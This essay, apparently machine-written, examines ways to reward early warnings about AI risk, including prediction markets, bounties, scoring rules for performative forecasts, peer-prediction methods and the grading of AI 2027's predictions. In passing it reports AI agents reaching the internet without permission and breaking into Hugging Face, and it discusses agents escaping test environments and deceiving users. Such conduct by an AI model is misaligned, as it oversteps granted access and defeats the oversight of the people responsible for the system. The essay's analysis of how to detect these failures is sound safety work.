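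According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), the analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts around OpenAI events. In one case, 13 new accounts bet over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched a web browser. Such patterns don't prove insider trading, and OpenAI hasn't said which trades its former employee made. Every event Tech Times names is a product launch or a change of leadership. If insiders did trade, they bet on news that many people wanted to bet on and revealed nothing about dangers.

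The exchanges' position on insider trading has been ambiguous. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Kalshi and Polymarket actively courted people with inside information because their bets provide a "signal". Yet Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast for insider trading, Roberts (2026) reported in February in *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*. In October Kalshi's chief executive argued that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). But transparency helps investigators only after the trade has moved the public price.

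Other employers have also written rules on prediction markets. Apple restricted its employees' participation in November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say* reports that JPMorgan Chase bars staff from trading on confidential information, while Goldman Sachs bars them from whole categories, including political events and financial markets. If an AI company adopted a rule like JPMorgan's, its safety researchers could still bet on a competitor's model using published test results, but a ban on every contract about AI would exclude some of the best-informed forecasters even when they used only public evidence.

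### Should insiders trade on hidden risks?

*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues for letting insiders trade, because markets can draw out what they know and so keep policymakers and the public aware of what is happening inside AI laboratories. It also suggests subsidising the most important markets. A market open to OpenAI's staff might have moved in June, after the company's agents reached the internet without permission but before they attacked Hugging Face.

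The author also lists difficulties. Some leaks are dangerous, and people may behave worse if they expect a leak. Markets could also concentrate more wealth in the laboratories, whose staff have better information and better trading software. And a trader who expects human extinction has no reason to buy a share that pays out afterwards.

Employees also owe their employer confidentiality, and breaking it can harm third parties. A US soldier is reportedly accused of betting on Polymarket with advance knowledge of an operation against the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro (Mint's *Goldman Sachs bans bets on elections, markets*). If the accusation is true, anyone who noticed the bets could have warned the target. Attackers could likewise learn where to look from a sudden price rise on "Will company X disclose a serious flaw this month?" before the company had fixed the flaw.

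The most serious objection is that a trader might profit from harm they could have prevented. Suppose an on-call engineer at an AI company spends $1,000 on shares that sell for 5 cents and pay $1 each if an agent breaks into another organisation. The engineer would gain $19,000 from a break-in. If a monitoring tool then flags a suspicious run, the engineer has a financial reason to let it continue. Someone who has bet against a break-in has a financial reason to hide one until the deadline has passed.

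A company can get most of the benefit without these risks by collecting forecasts from its staff confidentially, paying a flat fee for taking part, and giving the median forecast to its board and an outside evaluator. Staff who control the tests could take part unpaid. The public would learn less than from an open market, so the company should commit to publishing the figures after a fixed delay. An employee who knows that something dangerous has already happened should report it directly, because nobody could tell from a market price what went wrong.

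### Prizes for warnings that came true

A sponsor can also wait until the facts are known and then reward whoever gave the best warning. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* compares paying for AI safety research in general in advance with paying for it afterwards. Prizes suit problems where nobody can predict who will succeed and success is easy to verify. They work badly when researchers need to share early results, or when people can't afford to work unpaid in the hope of winning.

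Early warnings fit the first condition well, since the person who spots a danger may be a junior tester or an outsider. Verification is harder, because a prize for any dated warning that came true would reward people for issuing many warnings. Suppose someone registers 100 warnings about unrelated events, each with a 2% chance of happening. Without any special knowledge, they have an 87% chance of being right at least once. At $10,000 for each correct warning, they would win $20,000 on average.

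A prize for early warnings can reward someone who issues many warnings and gets a few right by luck. The sponsor can prevent this by requiring a probability with every warning and counting all of them. If someone gives a probability of 30% for each of 100 warnings when the prevailing forecast of 2% is right, their log scores relative to that forecast should total about −28, using natural logs. A small grant in advance would help people who can't afford to wait for a prize.

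A jury could judge warnings too vague for a formula, but its members would know how events turned out. One reader of Delaney's post proposed a "Rolling Hindsight" prize for making things go well. Starting with 2027, each year's contributions would be judged by ten different juries, one a year for ten years, and each jury would award $10 million. Ten years of contributions would therefore bring 100 awards totaling $1 billion. A much smaller version could work for warnings. A later jury could still reward a warning given in May that a company confirmed only in August, or three years later. Repeated judging doesn't remove hindsight bias, though, so jurors should see the prevailing forecast from the day of each warning.

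Delaney also argues that a funder whose investments grow quickly should prefer to pay later. The same reader objected that someone who could double their own money in a year would value £2 million a year from now no more than £1 million today. Paying later therefore saves money only if the funder expects better returns than the forecaster does.

### Bounties for demonstrated failures

A bounty pays someone who makes a model misbehave and sends the developer evidence, if the developer can confirm it. Nobody has to state a probability or wait for a deadline. But the evidence shows only that the model can fail when someone tries to make it fail, whereas a forecast can cover how often it will fail in ordinary use. A forecast may also be worth making for a risk that can't earn a bounty because nobody can reproduce it yet, such as a failure with a 2% chance of happening.

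In Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, a review written in 2023, the author recommends trying three kinds of programme.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Access | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by an independent organisation | Dangerous capabilities beyond a set threshold | Public models | $1 million |
| Run by a laboratory with an expert panel | Problems that the panel considers worth fixing | Public models | $10,000 |
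| Invitation only | A range of criteria | Private systems, possibly before release | $100,000 |

The review estimates that a trial would cost between $50,000 and $500,000. Apart from the organisers' time, the main drawback it gives for small trials is that a laboratory paying for confidential reports may discourage people from publishing examples of danger they would have found anyway. With more capable models, the tests themselves could cause harm.

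The closest precedent at the time was OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest in 2022, which drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher felt that no entry had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, but mostly blamed the contest's design. In future, this researcher would ask each entrant for several examples of the same fault, to help distinguish recurring faults from one-off ones.

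*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reviews the large laboratories' more recent programmes. One at OpenAI pays for reports of agents that exceed their permissions or cause material harm, and one at Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of faults such as rogue actions. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new ways to make its models answer a set of harmful biological questions, and OpenAI offers $25,000 in a similar programme. Both biology programmes select their participants and require non-disclosure agreements.

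OpenAI's agent programme is the most relevant to warnings about break-ins, but its announcement requires a fault to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Its fuller rules accept less reliable faults if the effect is serious and the hunter can show that the result wasn't a fluke. According to the essay, the 50% standard is far too high. If each agent has a 1% chance of breaking out of a test, a developer that runs 1,200 agents should expect about 12 to do so. A hunter would need around 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a breakout at least once. A better standard for rare faults would base payment on the harm and the measured rate, and cover the cost of the runs.

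OpenAI had rewarded six reports since the programme began in July 2025, and the recent average payout was $250, the minimum. According to the essay, the most likely explanation for these low figures is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but low awareness of the programme or strict judging could also explain them. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why.

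A public bounty also couldn't have covered the main model behind the July attack, because OpenAI hadn't released it. That would have required an invitation programme with early access. Even in such a programme, a developer could use forecasts to decide where participants should look, for example by asking staff how likely someone is to find an escape within three months.

### When rival laboratories don't believe each other

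A laboratory may find strong evidence of danger and still fail to persuade its competitors, who would lose time if they acted on it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies two competing laboratories. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Either may suspect that the other is exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

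The paper's first result is a trap in which both laboratories fear losing their position in the race, so they demand so much evidence before acting that even a compelling warning doesn't lead to joint action. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory gives up 2 units to run a safety project that prevents a loss of 20 if the danger is real, and loses another 8 in the race if it starts alone. Acting alone is then worthwhile only if the danger is more than 50% likely, while acting together is worthwhile above 10%. At 30%, both would be better off acting together, but neither would start alone.

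The second result is that a laboratory can lose trust by disclosing only the evidence that makes a warning look most severe. Suppose a rival starts with a 10% belief in the danger and thinks the laboratory would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real. If the rival thinks the laboratory would also warn 10% of the time when there was no danger, a warning raises the rival's belief to 47%. If the rival suspects that this false alarm rate is 60%, the same warning raises its belief only to 13%.

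According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence for itself. In the example, suppose the rival can run a test that comes back positive 90% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. A positive result would raise the rival's belief that the danger is real from 13% to 73%, however little it trusts the sender. A laboratory that wants its rivals to act should therefore share the test itself and the results of every run, including the reassuring ones. If the details are too dangerous to share, an outside evaluator could repeat the test at both companies. A hash sent beforehand can prove when the laboratory made its forecast, but not that the evidence is sound.

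Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race between AI laboratories. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces competitors the danger is greater than they thought. It predicts little effect unless the disaster also changes what they stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. A laboratory that thinks it is more likely to win than its rival might even speed up. These predictions depend on the winner taking nearly everything, and laboratories that expected to share the market would have less reason to ignore the warning.

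## Warnings that change the outcome or cannot be checked

A warning that persuades a developer to act can make its author look wrong. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 40% chance that a new model's agents will break out of a test, while everyone else says 5%. If the developer does nothing, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24 and everyone else's is 0.36 (lower is better). If the developer responds to the warning with a change that cuts the chance to 5%, the expected scores become 0.17 for the forecaster and 0.05 for the others, so the forecaster scores worse than people who missed a real danger.

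A forecast of rising Covid-19 infections can lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents many of the predicted infections. Researchers call a forecast "performative" when publishing it changes the probability of the event.

### Why honesty can score worse

Suppose a developer takes more precautions when the published forecast is higher, so that publishing p makes the true probability

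q = 0.4 − 0.5p

With no forecast, the chance of a breakout would be 40%. Publishing a forecast of 40% lowers the chance to 20%, which makes the forecast wrong. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is about 26.7%, the solution to p = 0.4 − 0.5p.

The Brier score doesn't reward that number. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event whose true probability is q, the expected score is still (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the forecaster's squared error, and the second is the uncertainty in the event. Here, the forecaster can reduce that uncertainty by frightening the developer.

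| Published forecast | True chance afterwards | Error | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7% | 26.7% | 0 | 0.1956 | 0.1956 |
| 32.5% | 23.75% | 0.0077 | 0.1811 | 0.1888 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |

Substituting for q gives an expected score of 2p² − 1.3p + 0.4, which is lowest at p = 0.325. A forecaster who cares only about the score will therefore forecast 32.5%, even though the true probability will then be about 24%.

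That exaggeration at least makes the developer more careful. When the honest forecast is above 50%, the incentive reverses. If the formula were 0.9 − 0.5p, the honest forecast would be 60%, but reporting 57.5% would score best. The developer would then be slightly less careful, and the chance of a breakout would rise to about 61%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they find cases where only one honest forecast exists and a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example,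 this limit is 0.5 × 17.5, or 8.75 percentage points, which equals the gap between 32.5% and 23.75%.

For yes-or-no questions, a sponsor can make the forecast's error as small as it likes by choosing a special scoring rule, but the expert's stakes then vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an expert with millions of dollars at stake near 67% and a few cents near 50%, and they prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar defect. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Alan Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and it presents a simple class of rules that avoids this in the paper's own model, which includes audits.

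Using many forecasters is a more practical way to reduce the error. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market comes close to an honest forecast if each trader has little weight in it. If the developer in the first example responds to the average of 20 forecasts, each person has a twentieth of the influence, and the best individual report falls to 27.0%, when the true chance is 26.5%. But this doesn't help a single researcher whose warning everyone reads.

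A sponsor can also remove the uncertainty term from the score if the event can happen many times. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a formula for this. If n sessions with an agent follow the forecast f, and a share s of them go wrong, the score is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in s. In the example, this score averages 0.0077 for a forecast of 32.5% and zero for the honest 26.7%, so honesty becomes the best strategy. The score requires at least two comparable sessions, and many more to be reliable, so it can't be used for a break-in that would happen at most once.

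### Forecasting what would happen without the fix

The forecaster can instead give a conditional forecast, such as a 40% chance of a breakout "if the company releases the model without this change". If the company makes the change, the forecast is void and doesn't count as a mistake.

Boeken and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an extreme case. Suppose a government imposes distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%, distancing always prevents the wave, and a wave always comes without it. Any forecast that gives only one probability is then wrong. But a pair of forecasts, 100% without distancing and 0% with it, is right whatever the government does.

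This works only if the condition covers every way the forecast can affect the event. If the company releases the model unchanged but monitors it more closely because of the warning, the forecast has still altered the outcome. Some Covid forecasters avoided the problem by predicting only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect. For a warning about AI, such a short horizon would also leave the developer little time to act.

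Conditional forecasts have two other weaknesses. The first is that forecasters can steer the decision towards the option they find easiest to predict. Boeken and colleagues imagine a traffic forecaster who finds Route A hard to predict and falsely announces a bad jam there. Drivers switch to Route B, which the forecaster can predict well, and nobody tests the false claim about Route A.

Companies also don't choose at random when to skip a fix. Suppose a company's private tests are equally likely to look good or bad. Without the fix, the chance of a breakout is 4% if the tests look good and 40% if they look bad. The company skips the fix 90% of the time after good tests and 10% of the time after bad ones. The correct forecast for "if the company skips the fix" is then only 7.6%, because skipping it usually means the tests looked good. If the company decided to skip the fix without looking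 at the tests, the chance would be 22%, so a company that read 7.6% as the risk of skipping the fix would badly underestimate it.

### Markets that sometimes choose at random

Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts to make decisions. A company would run one market for each option, choose the option with the best forecast and void the other markets. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could profit from lying. In its example, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, and the market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third.

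If this trader is honest, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing, because they haven't improved the forecast for wind. But if the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The trader then earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has made what the trader believes is the worse investment.

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, the same researchers give a remedy:

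1. The company announces a probability above zero for every option. The best option according to the market can have by far the highest probability.
2. It chooses by a random draw with those probabilities.
3. It divides each trader's score by the probability of the option it drew.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that a developer will make a safety change and a 5% chance that it will release the model without the change. The market can score forecasts about releasing without the change only one time in 20, so it multiplies those scores by 20. Traders therefore can't gain by making either option more likely. The researchers prove that some randomness is unavoidable, because no market can give a strict incentive for honesty about an option that it never chooses.

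This method requires the developer to release the version it considers more dangerous one time in 20, which no responsible company would do if the danger were a serious break-in. It is better suited to choices where every option is tolerable, such as which of two monitoring tools to try first. Reweighting also multiplies the possible payments. A market that could cost its sponsor $4,610 without reweighting could cost about $92,000 with a 5% draw and $461,000 with a 1% draw. Traders' possible losses grow in the same way. Wang points out in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* that debts on both sides can be hard to track, and proposes a version in which traders buy securities instead.

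### Paying for the fix, or testing the old model

A sponsor that can't choose at random could pay the forecaster partly according to how well things turn out. Yiling Chen and colleagues show that this can get honest advice from a single expert who is asked to recommend an action. Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy, which also gives the expert a reason to report the right probability for the option the sponsor chooses.

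Suppose a break-in would cost a developer $1 million, and a $100,000 fix would lower its chance from 30% to 5%. The developer expects to lose $300,000 without the fix and $150,000 with it, including the price of the fix. It offers the forecaster a fee that falls by $1 for every $100 the developer loses, so the forecaster expects $1,500 more if the developer makes the fix. An accuracy bonus of up to $1,000 would then be too small to reward the forecaster for misleading the developer.

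To set the bonus, the developer has to know roughly how much better one option is than another. If they are almost equally good, the bonus must be tiny. The fee also depends on luck and on other people's work, since a good warning followed by a badly made fix can pay less than no warning in a quiet year. A flat payment for every warning that leads to a fix would be simpler, but it would reward people for frightening developers into unnecessary fixes.

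Testing the unmodified model avoids most of these difficulties. The developer fixes the version it releases but keeps a copy of the old one and runs it in a closed setting. If the old copy breaks out, the forecaster who said 40% gets a Brier score of 0.36 and those who said 5% get 0.90, even though the released model caused no trouble.

The developer has to pay for the extra runs, and they only show how the model behaves in a test, which it may recognise as a test. The setting must also actually be closed, so a developer that deliberately runs a model it expects to break out needs stronger isolation than an ordinary test requires. Even so, these runs seem the best remedy for most warnings about agents, because they resolve the original forecast without releasing a dangerous model.

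### When nobody sees the outcome

Some warnings can't be tested this way. A company may keep a break-in secret, an AI takeover may be decades away, and people who read the same log may disagree about whether an agent deceived its user. In such cases, a sponsor can score people by comparing their answers with one another's.

**Bayesian truth serum.** This method, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for their own answer and for the share of other people who will give each answer. It gives a high score to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

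ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second part of the score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 laboratory employees in confidence whether they know of an agent that left its test environment this year. If 20% say yes and the predicted share was 8%, a yes scores ln(0.20/0.08), or +0.92. If 80% say no and the predicted share was 91%, a no scores −0.13. Someone who knows of an escape will probably think escapes are more common than their colleagues do, so they expect yes to be more common than predicted and have a reason to admit what they know.

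The argument depends on a large group whose members start from the same general view and treat their own experience as evidence about other people's. It also depends on most others answering honestly, so people who agree on their answers beforehand can defeat the method. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study by Frank and co-authors in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. That result is encouraging for a confidential staff survey, but it is weaker evidence that the method would forecast rare events well.

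In reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

But people can also agree without doing any work. In the paper's example, three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize if they all give the same number, so they could all say zero. If they know that at least one forecaster always researches the question properly, the others must research it too to win. This assumes that everyone who does the research expects the others to reach the same answer.

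The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions in early June 2021 about outcomes at the end of the month, such as Covid cases and oil prices. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win prizes. They told a second group, the reciprocal scoring group, that prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 elite forecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the first two groups were about equally accurate (−0.53 and −0.52), and both beat the lottery group (−0.34). On a second measure, which used people's full range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the first group.

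This is good evidence that people work as hard to match experts as to match reality, but weaker evidence about questions whose answers can't be checked, because the panel was itself competing for prizes based on real outcomes. The experiment didn't test two groups that had only each other to match.

In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect US Covid deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83). They also forecast total deaths if policy did not change suddenly, which anyone could later check. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the US reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but that year's count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. Two teams can therefore agree with each other and both be far off. In a survey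 afterwards, seven of the 19 participants who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed.

**Self-resolving markets.** Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, adapt Hanson's market to questions without an answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see every earlier forecast. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else gets paid for improving on the forecast before theirs, with the final forecast r standing in for the outcome:

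r × ln(p/previous p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − previous p))

Someone who raises the forecast from 5% to 30% earns 0.22 if the market ends at 25% and loses 0.20 if it ends back at 5%. The last forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the person making it knows everything the earlier forecasts revealed, plus some information of their own.

To prove that honesty is an equilibrium, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that everyone is rational, knows that the others are too and starts from the same beliefs. Each person's evidence must be at least slightly informative and, given the true answer, independent of the others' evidence. Enough people must also forecast after a forecaster to keep that person from swaying the final number much. If nobody moves the forecast, nobody earns anything, so the market at least doesn't pay a group to repeat the opening number.

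Experiments don't yet support self-resolving markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had thought they were in an ordinary market, so their accuracy isn't evidence of how people behave when they know that only the final price matters. The review compares a self-resolving market to a bubble, because nothing outside the market fixes its price.

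### A judge who examines one case in ten

A trusted judge's verdict can replace the missing outcome, but careful judgement takes hours. In July 2020, the research organisation Ought ran a contest to test whether other people could do most of this work. The judge was Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Contestants were asked when a majority of leading researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would agree with safety concerns. Shah defined the answer by imagined yearly conversations with leading AI researchers, which nobody was going to hold, so the question could never resolve.

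Shah spent about 30 minutes on an initial forecast. Contestants then posted arguments and predicted what he would believe after reading the whole discussion, and he set aside two to five hours for a final forecast. The closest prediction won $200. He also rated each comment from 0 to 5 by how much it had changed his thinking, and a lottery weighted by those ratings awarded another $200.

Shah's final forecast gave a 3% chance that a majority already agreed, up from 0.1%. He also raised the chance that a majority would agree only after 2100, or never, from 35% to 40%. Ethan Perez, who made the closest prediction, said he had assumed Shah wouldn't change his mind much, then adjusted the initial forecast according to the number of comments and their upvotes. He won by predicting the judge and the discussion, which doesn't necessarily require any new insight into AI researchers.

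The contest covered only one question, and Shah examined it in full. Ought intended that, in regular use, he would examine only one in ten. For the other nine, he would skim the main arguments and adopt the contestants' prediction as his own. If a full examination takes four hours, 100 questions would need 40 hours of detailed work instead of 400. Contestants wouldn't know which questions he would examine, so they would have to take all of them seriously.

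A laboratory could use this method to decide whether agents had deceived users in 100 sessions. It would collect the forecasts, examine ten sessions chosen at random, and pay ten times the normal reward for forecasts on those ten. It could also examine disputed sessions more often. If it examined half of the disputed sessions and 5% of the others, it would multiply the rewards by 2 and 20 respectively, the same correction that decision markets use.

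The drawback of a random draw is that rewards depend partly on luck. If each session has a one-in-ten chance of being examined, someone who warns about only three sessions has a 73% chance that the judge will examine none of them. Larger but rarer payments also suit people who can afford to wait. The laboratory should make the draw after the forecasts are submitted, and let someone outside the team run it.

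### Do these methods punish a lone warner?

These methods all reward people for anticipating what others will say, but an early warner by definition disagrees with them. Srinivasan and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that simply paying people to agree reveals only what everyone already knows.

To test the objection, suppose everyone else forecasts 5%, but one forecaster believes 30% because of private evidence. The table shows when that forecaster would earn more by giving the warning than by going along with the others.

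| Method | When the warning earns more |
|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | The warner's answer is more common than people predicted, relative to the usual answer |
| Reciprocal scoring | The other group's median ends above 17.5% |
| Self-resolving market | The final forecast is above 14.6% |
| Random examination by a judge | The judge's final view is above 17.5% |

(The figures of 17.5% assume that rewards depend on the squared distance between the two forecasts.)

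Bayesian truth serum can reward a minority. In the survey of laboratory employees, the 20% who said yes scored higher than the 80% who said no. But if only one person in 100 says yes and the predicted share was 2%, that person scores −0.69. The method can therefore reveal a worry that many people hold privately, but it penalises someone who is alone in having one.

The objection is strongest against reciprocal scoring. If the other group's median will stay at 5%, the forecaster does best to report 5% and withhold the evidence. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. That may work for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for a confidential log at an AI company. If each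 outsider has a 0.1% chance of learning what the log contains, the whole team will miss it 95% of the time. Even if one person finds it, the median won't move much until about half of the team believes it.

In a self-resolving market, a warner earns money only if later forecasters believe the warning. In theory, they infer that the warner knows something and keep the price up, but they may take an unexplained jump from 5% to 30% for a mistake and reverse it. A warner who can publish the evidence should do well, while one bound by a confidentiality agreement may lose money even if they are right.

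A judge gives a lone warner the best chance, because the warner has to convince only one person who has agreed to spend hours on the arguments. Ought's second prize rewarded contestants for changing Shah's mind, however few people agreed with them. But a judge who never sees the warner's private evidence will probably side with the majority, and contestants who expect that will side with it too.

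In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for topics such as long-range scenarios. Supplementing accuracy scores seems the right role for any method based on agreement. For a secret event inside a company, a sponsor would do better to appoint a judge who can read the logs under a confidentiality agreement. The warner could then point the judge to the evidence without having to persuade a crowd that isn't allowed to see it.

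## Judging a record of warnings

Before spending hours on a lone warner's case, a judge will want to know how that person's earlier warnings turned out. If those warnings were scored forecasts, the judge can fairly easily compare their scores with those of the prevailing forecast. But most people who warn about AI have never made scored forecasts, so somebody has to grade sentences from their old essays and posts.

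### Turning old texts into a record

An admirer will quote the warnings that came true, and a critic will quote the others. A fairer method has four steps:

1. Choose the texts by a rule, such as everything the person published about AI between two dates, and copy out every claim about what AI systems will do.
2. Give the claims to someone who hasn't looked up the outcomes. That person writes criteria and a deadline for each claim, and estimates what informed people expected at the time.
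3. Have at least two other people grade all the claims separately, and report how often they agree.
4. Publish every grade, including the misses and the claims that were too vague to grade.

The second step is the hardest, because anyone who follows AI already knows about the break-in at Hugging Face, and hindsight bias will affect the criteria they write. Mixing in invented claims, some of them the opposite of real ones, partly fixes this, because the person writing the criteria can't tell which claims the author actually made.

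In *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, Jessica Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025. She marked one correct, one partly correct and ten wholly or mostly wrong, including one of her own. Another of the ten was a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor marked it "False in the relevant sense" because she doesn't consider the number of lines a relevant measure. Her reading is reasonable, but a grader who had decided beforehand to count lines might have reached a different verdict.

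Taylor calls her collection a "convenience sample" and notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect impressive AI, so ten misses out of 12 don't show that AI forecasters in general expect too much. Only one of the 12 predictions gave a probability: a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

### Extracting claims with a language model

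Reading everything a person has written is tedious, but a language model can do it. The GitHub user jonnyspicer has published a prompt for turning a text into a list of clear predictions about AI, each with the year in which someone can judge it.

The prompt has several weak points. If a warning gives no deadline, the model assigns a "reasonable" year. A 2021 warning that AI agents will break into computers could then become a miss with a 2025 deadline or a hit with a 2027 one, though its author chose neither. The model also leaves out vague claims, so a person who made three precise warnings and 50 vague ones seems to have made only three. And the prompt rejects any output with a confidence field, so a 30% forecast looks the same as a 95% one.

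A model can also attribute a prediction to the wrong person. In the prompt's sample passage, set in an imagined 2023, almost half of the people worried about AI risk think a "point-of-no-return" will probably come by 2030. This is a prediction about what people would believe in 2023, but a careless reader could record it as a prediction about 2030.

Newer models may also have training data that covers what happened, and could word a claim to fit the outcome. A grader could use an older model whose training data ends before the events, and have a person compare a random sample of the extracted claims with the original text.

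### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might automate its own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the scenario's predictions for 2025.

For claims with numbers, they divided the actual speed of progress by the predicted speed, so 100% means progress was on schedule. Averaging the results by category gave roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. That is a sensible reason, but it would be more convincing if they had announced it before seeing the results.

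Grades for single claims also depend on the grader's choices. The scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025. Its authors give the best actual score as 74.5%, barely above the 72% they started from. But *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives the same model 80% and a later one 82% in September, and treats the prediction as about a month late. The higher scores probably come from letting the model make several attempts. On another measure, the length of coding task that AI can complete, progress was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the scenario's authors originally published a graph with an error.

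No formula covers the claims without numbers, so the authors commented on each passage themselves, with verdicts such as "seems correct" and "broadly accurate". For example, the scenario said that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The authors named a possible counterexample, when xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They left it undecided because their prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked, and this behaviour was only partly provoked. Among other loose wording that readers found, one reader pointed out that the scenario had models updated "frequently" without saying how often.

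A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts the pace at 70% to 90%, or "about 75%". The rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the authors also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and some of those about computing power. Their biggest error was about how many people would name AI as an important issue, and they wonder whether they should have used a better measure than the survey. They might be right, but they would have had little reason to question the survey if its results had matched their prediction.

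Both grades are useful estimates of how far reality lags behind the scenario, and the authors deserve credit for publishing their misses. The grades are weaker evidence of the authors' skill, because the scenario was faster than some of them expected. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, for example, was 2030. There is also no prevailing forecast to compare the scenario with, although FutureSearch (2026) comes close to supplying one. Its forecasters studied the scenario's models in 2025 and expected slower progress. A year later they wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality, which is stronger evidence than the same statement from the authors would be.

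### Did the dangers arrive first?

An independent observer who works on AI adoption in Hamburg has extracted 53 claims from the scenario. The original post, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), appeared on the forum LessWrong in April 2026 with these results:

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The author reports that 51% of the claims are confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding claims that are still emerging or untestable would raise this to 27 of 31, or 87%.

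The post's main finding is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a model in the scenario was due to. But finding flaws is itself a capability, so the pattern depends partly on which claims the author classes as risks. The table isn't divided by topic, and it has only three claims ahead of schedule and four behind, too few to establish a general pattern.

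AI agents gather the tracker's evidence each week, and the author approves every change of status. Each claim has a page that lists the evidence on both sides and what would change the verdict, so readers can check individual grades. The author also wants to "create a sense of urgency", which is a good reason for a second person to grade the same claims.

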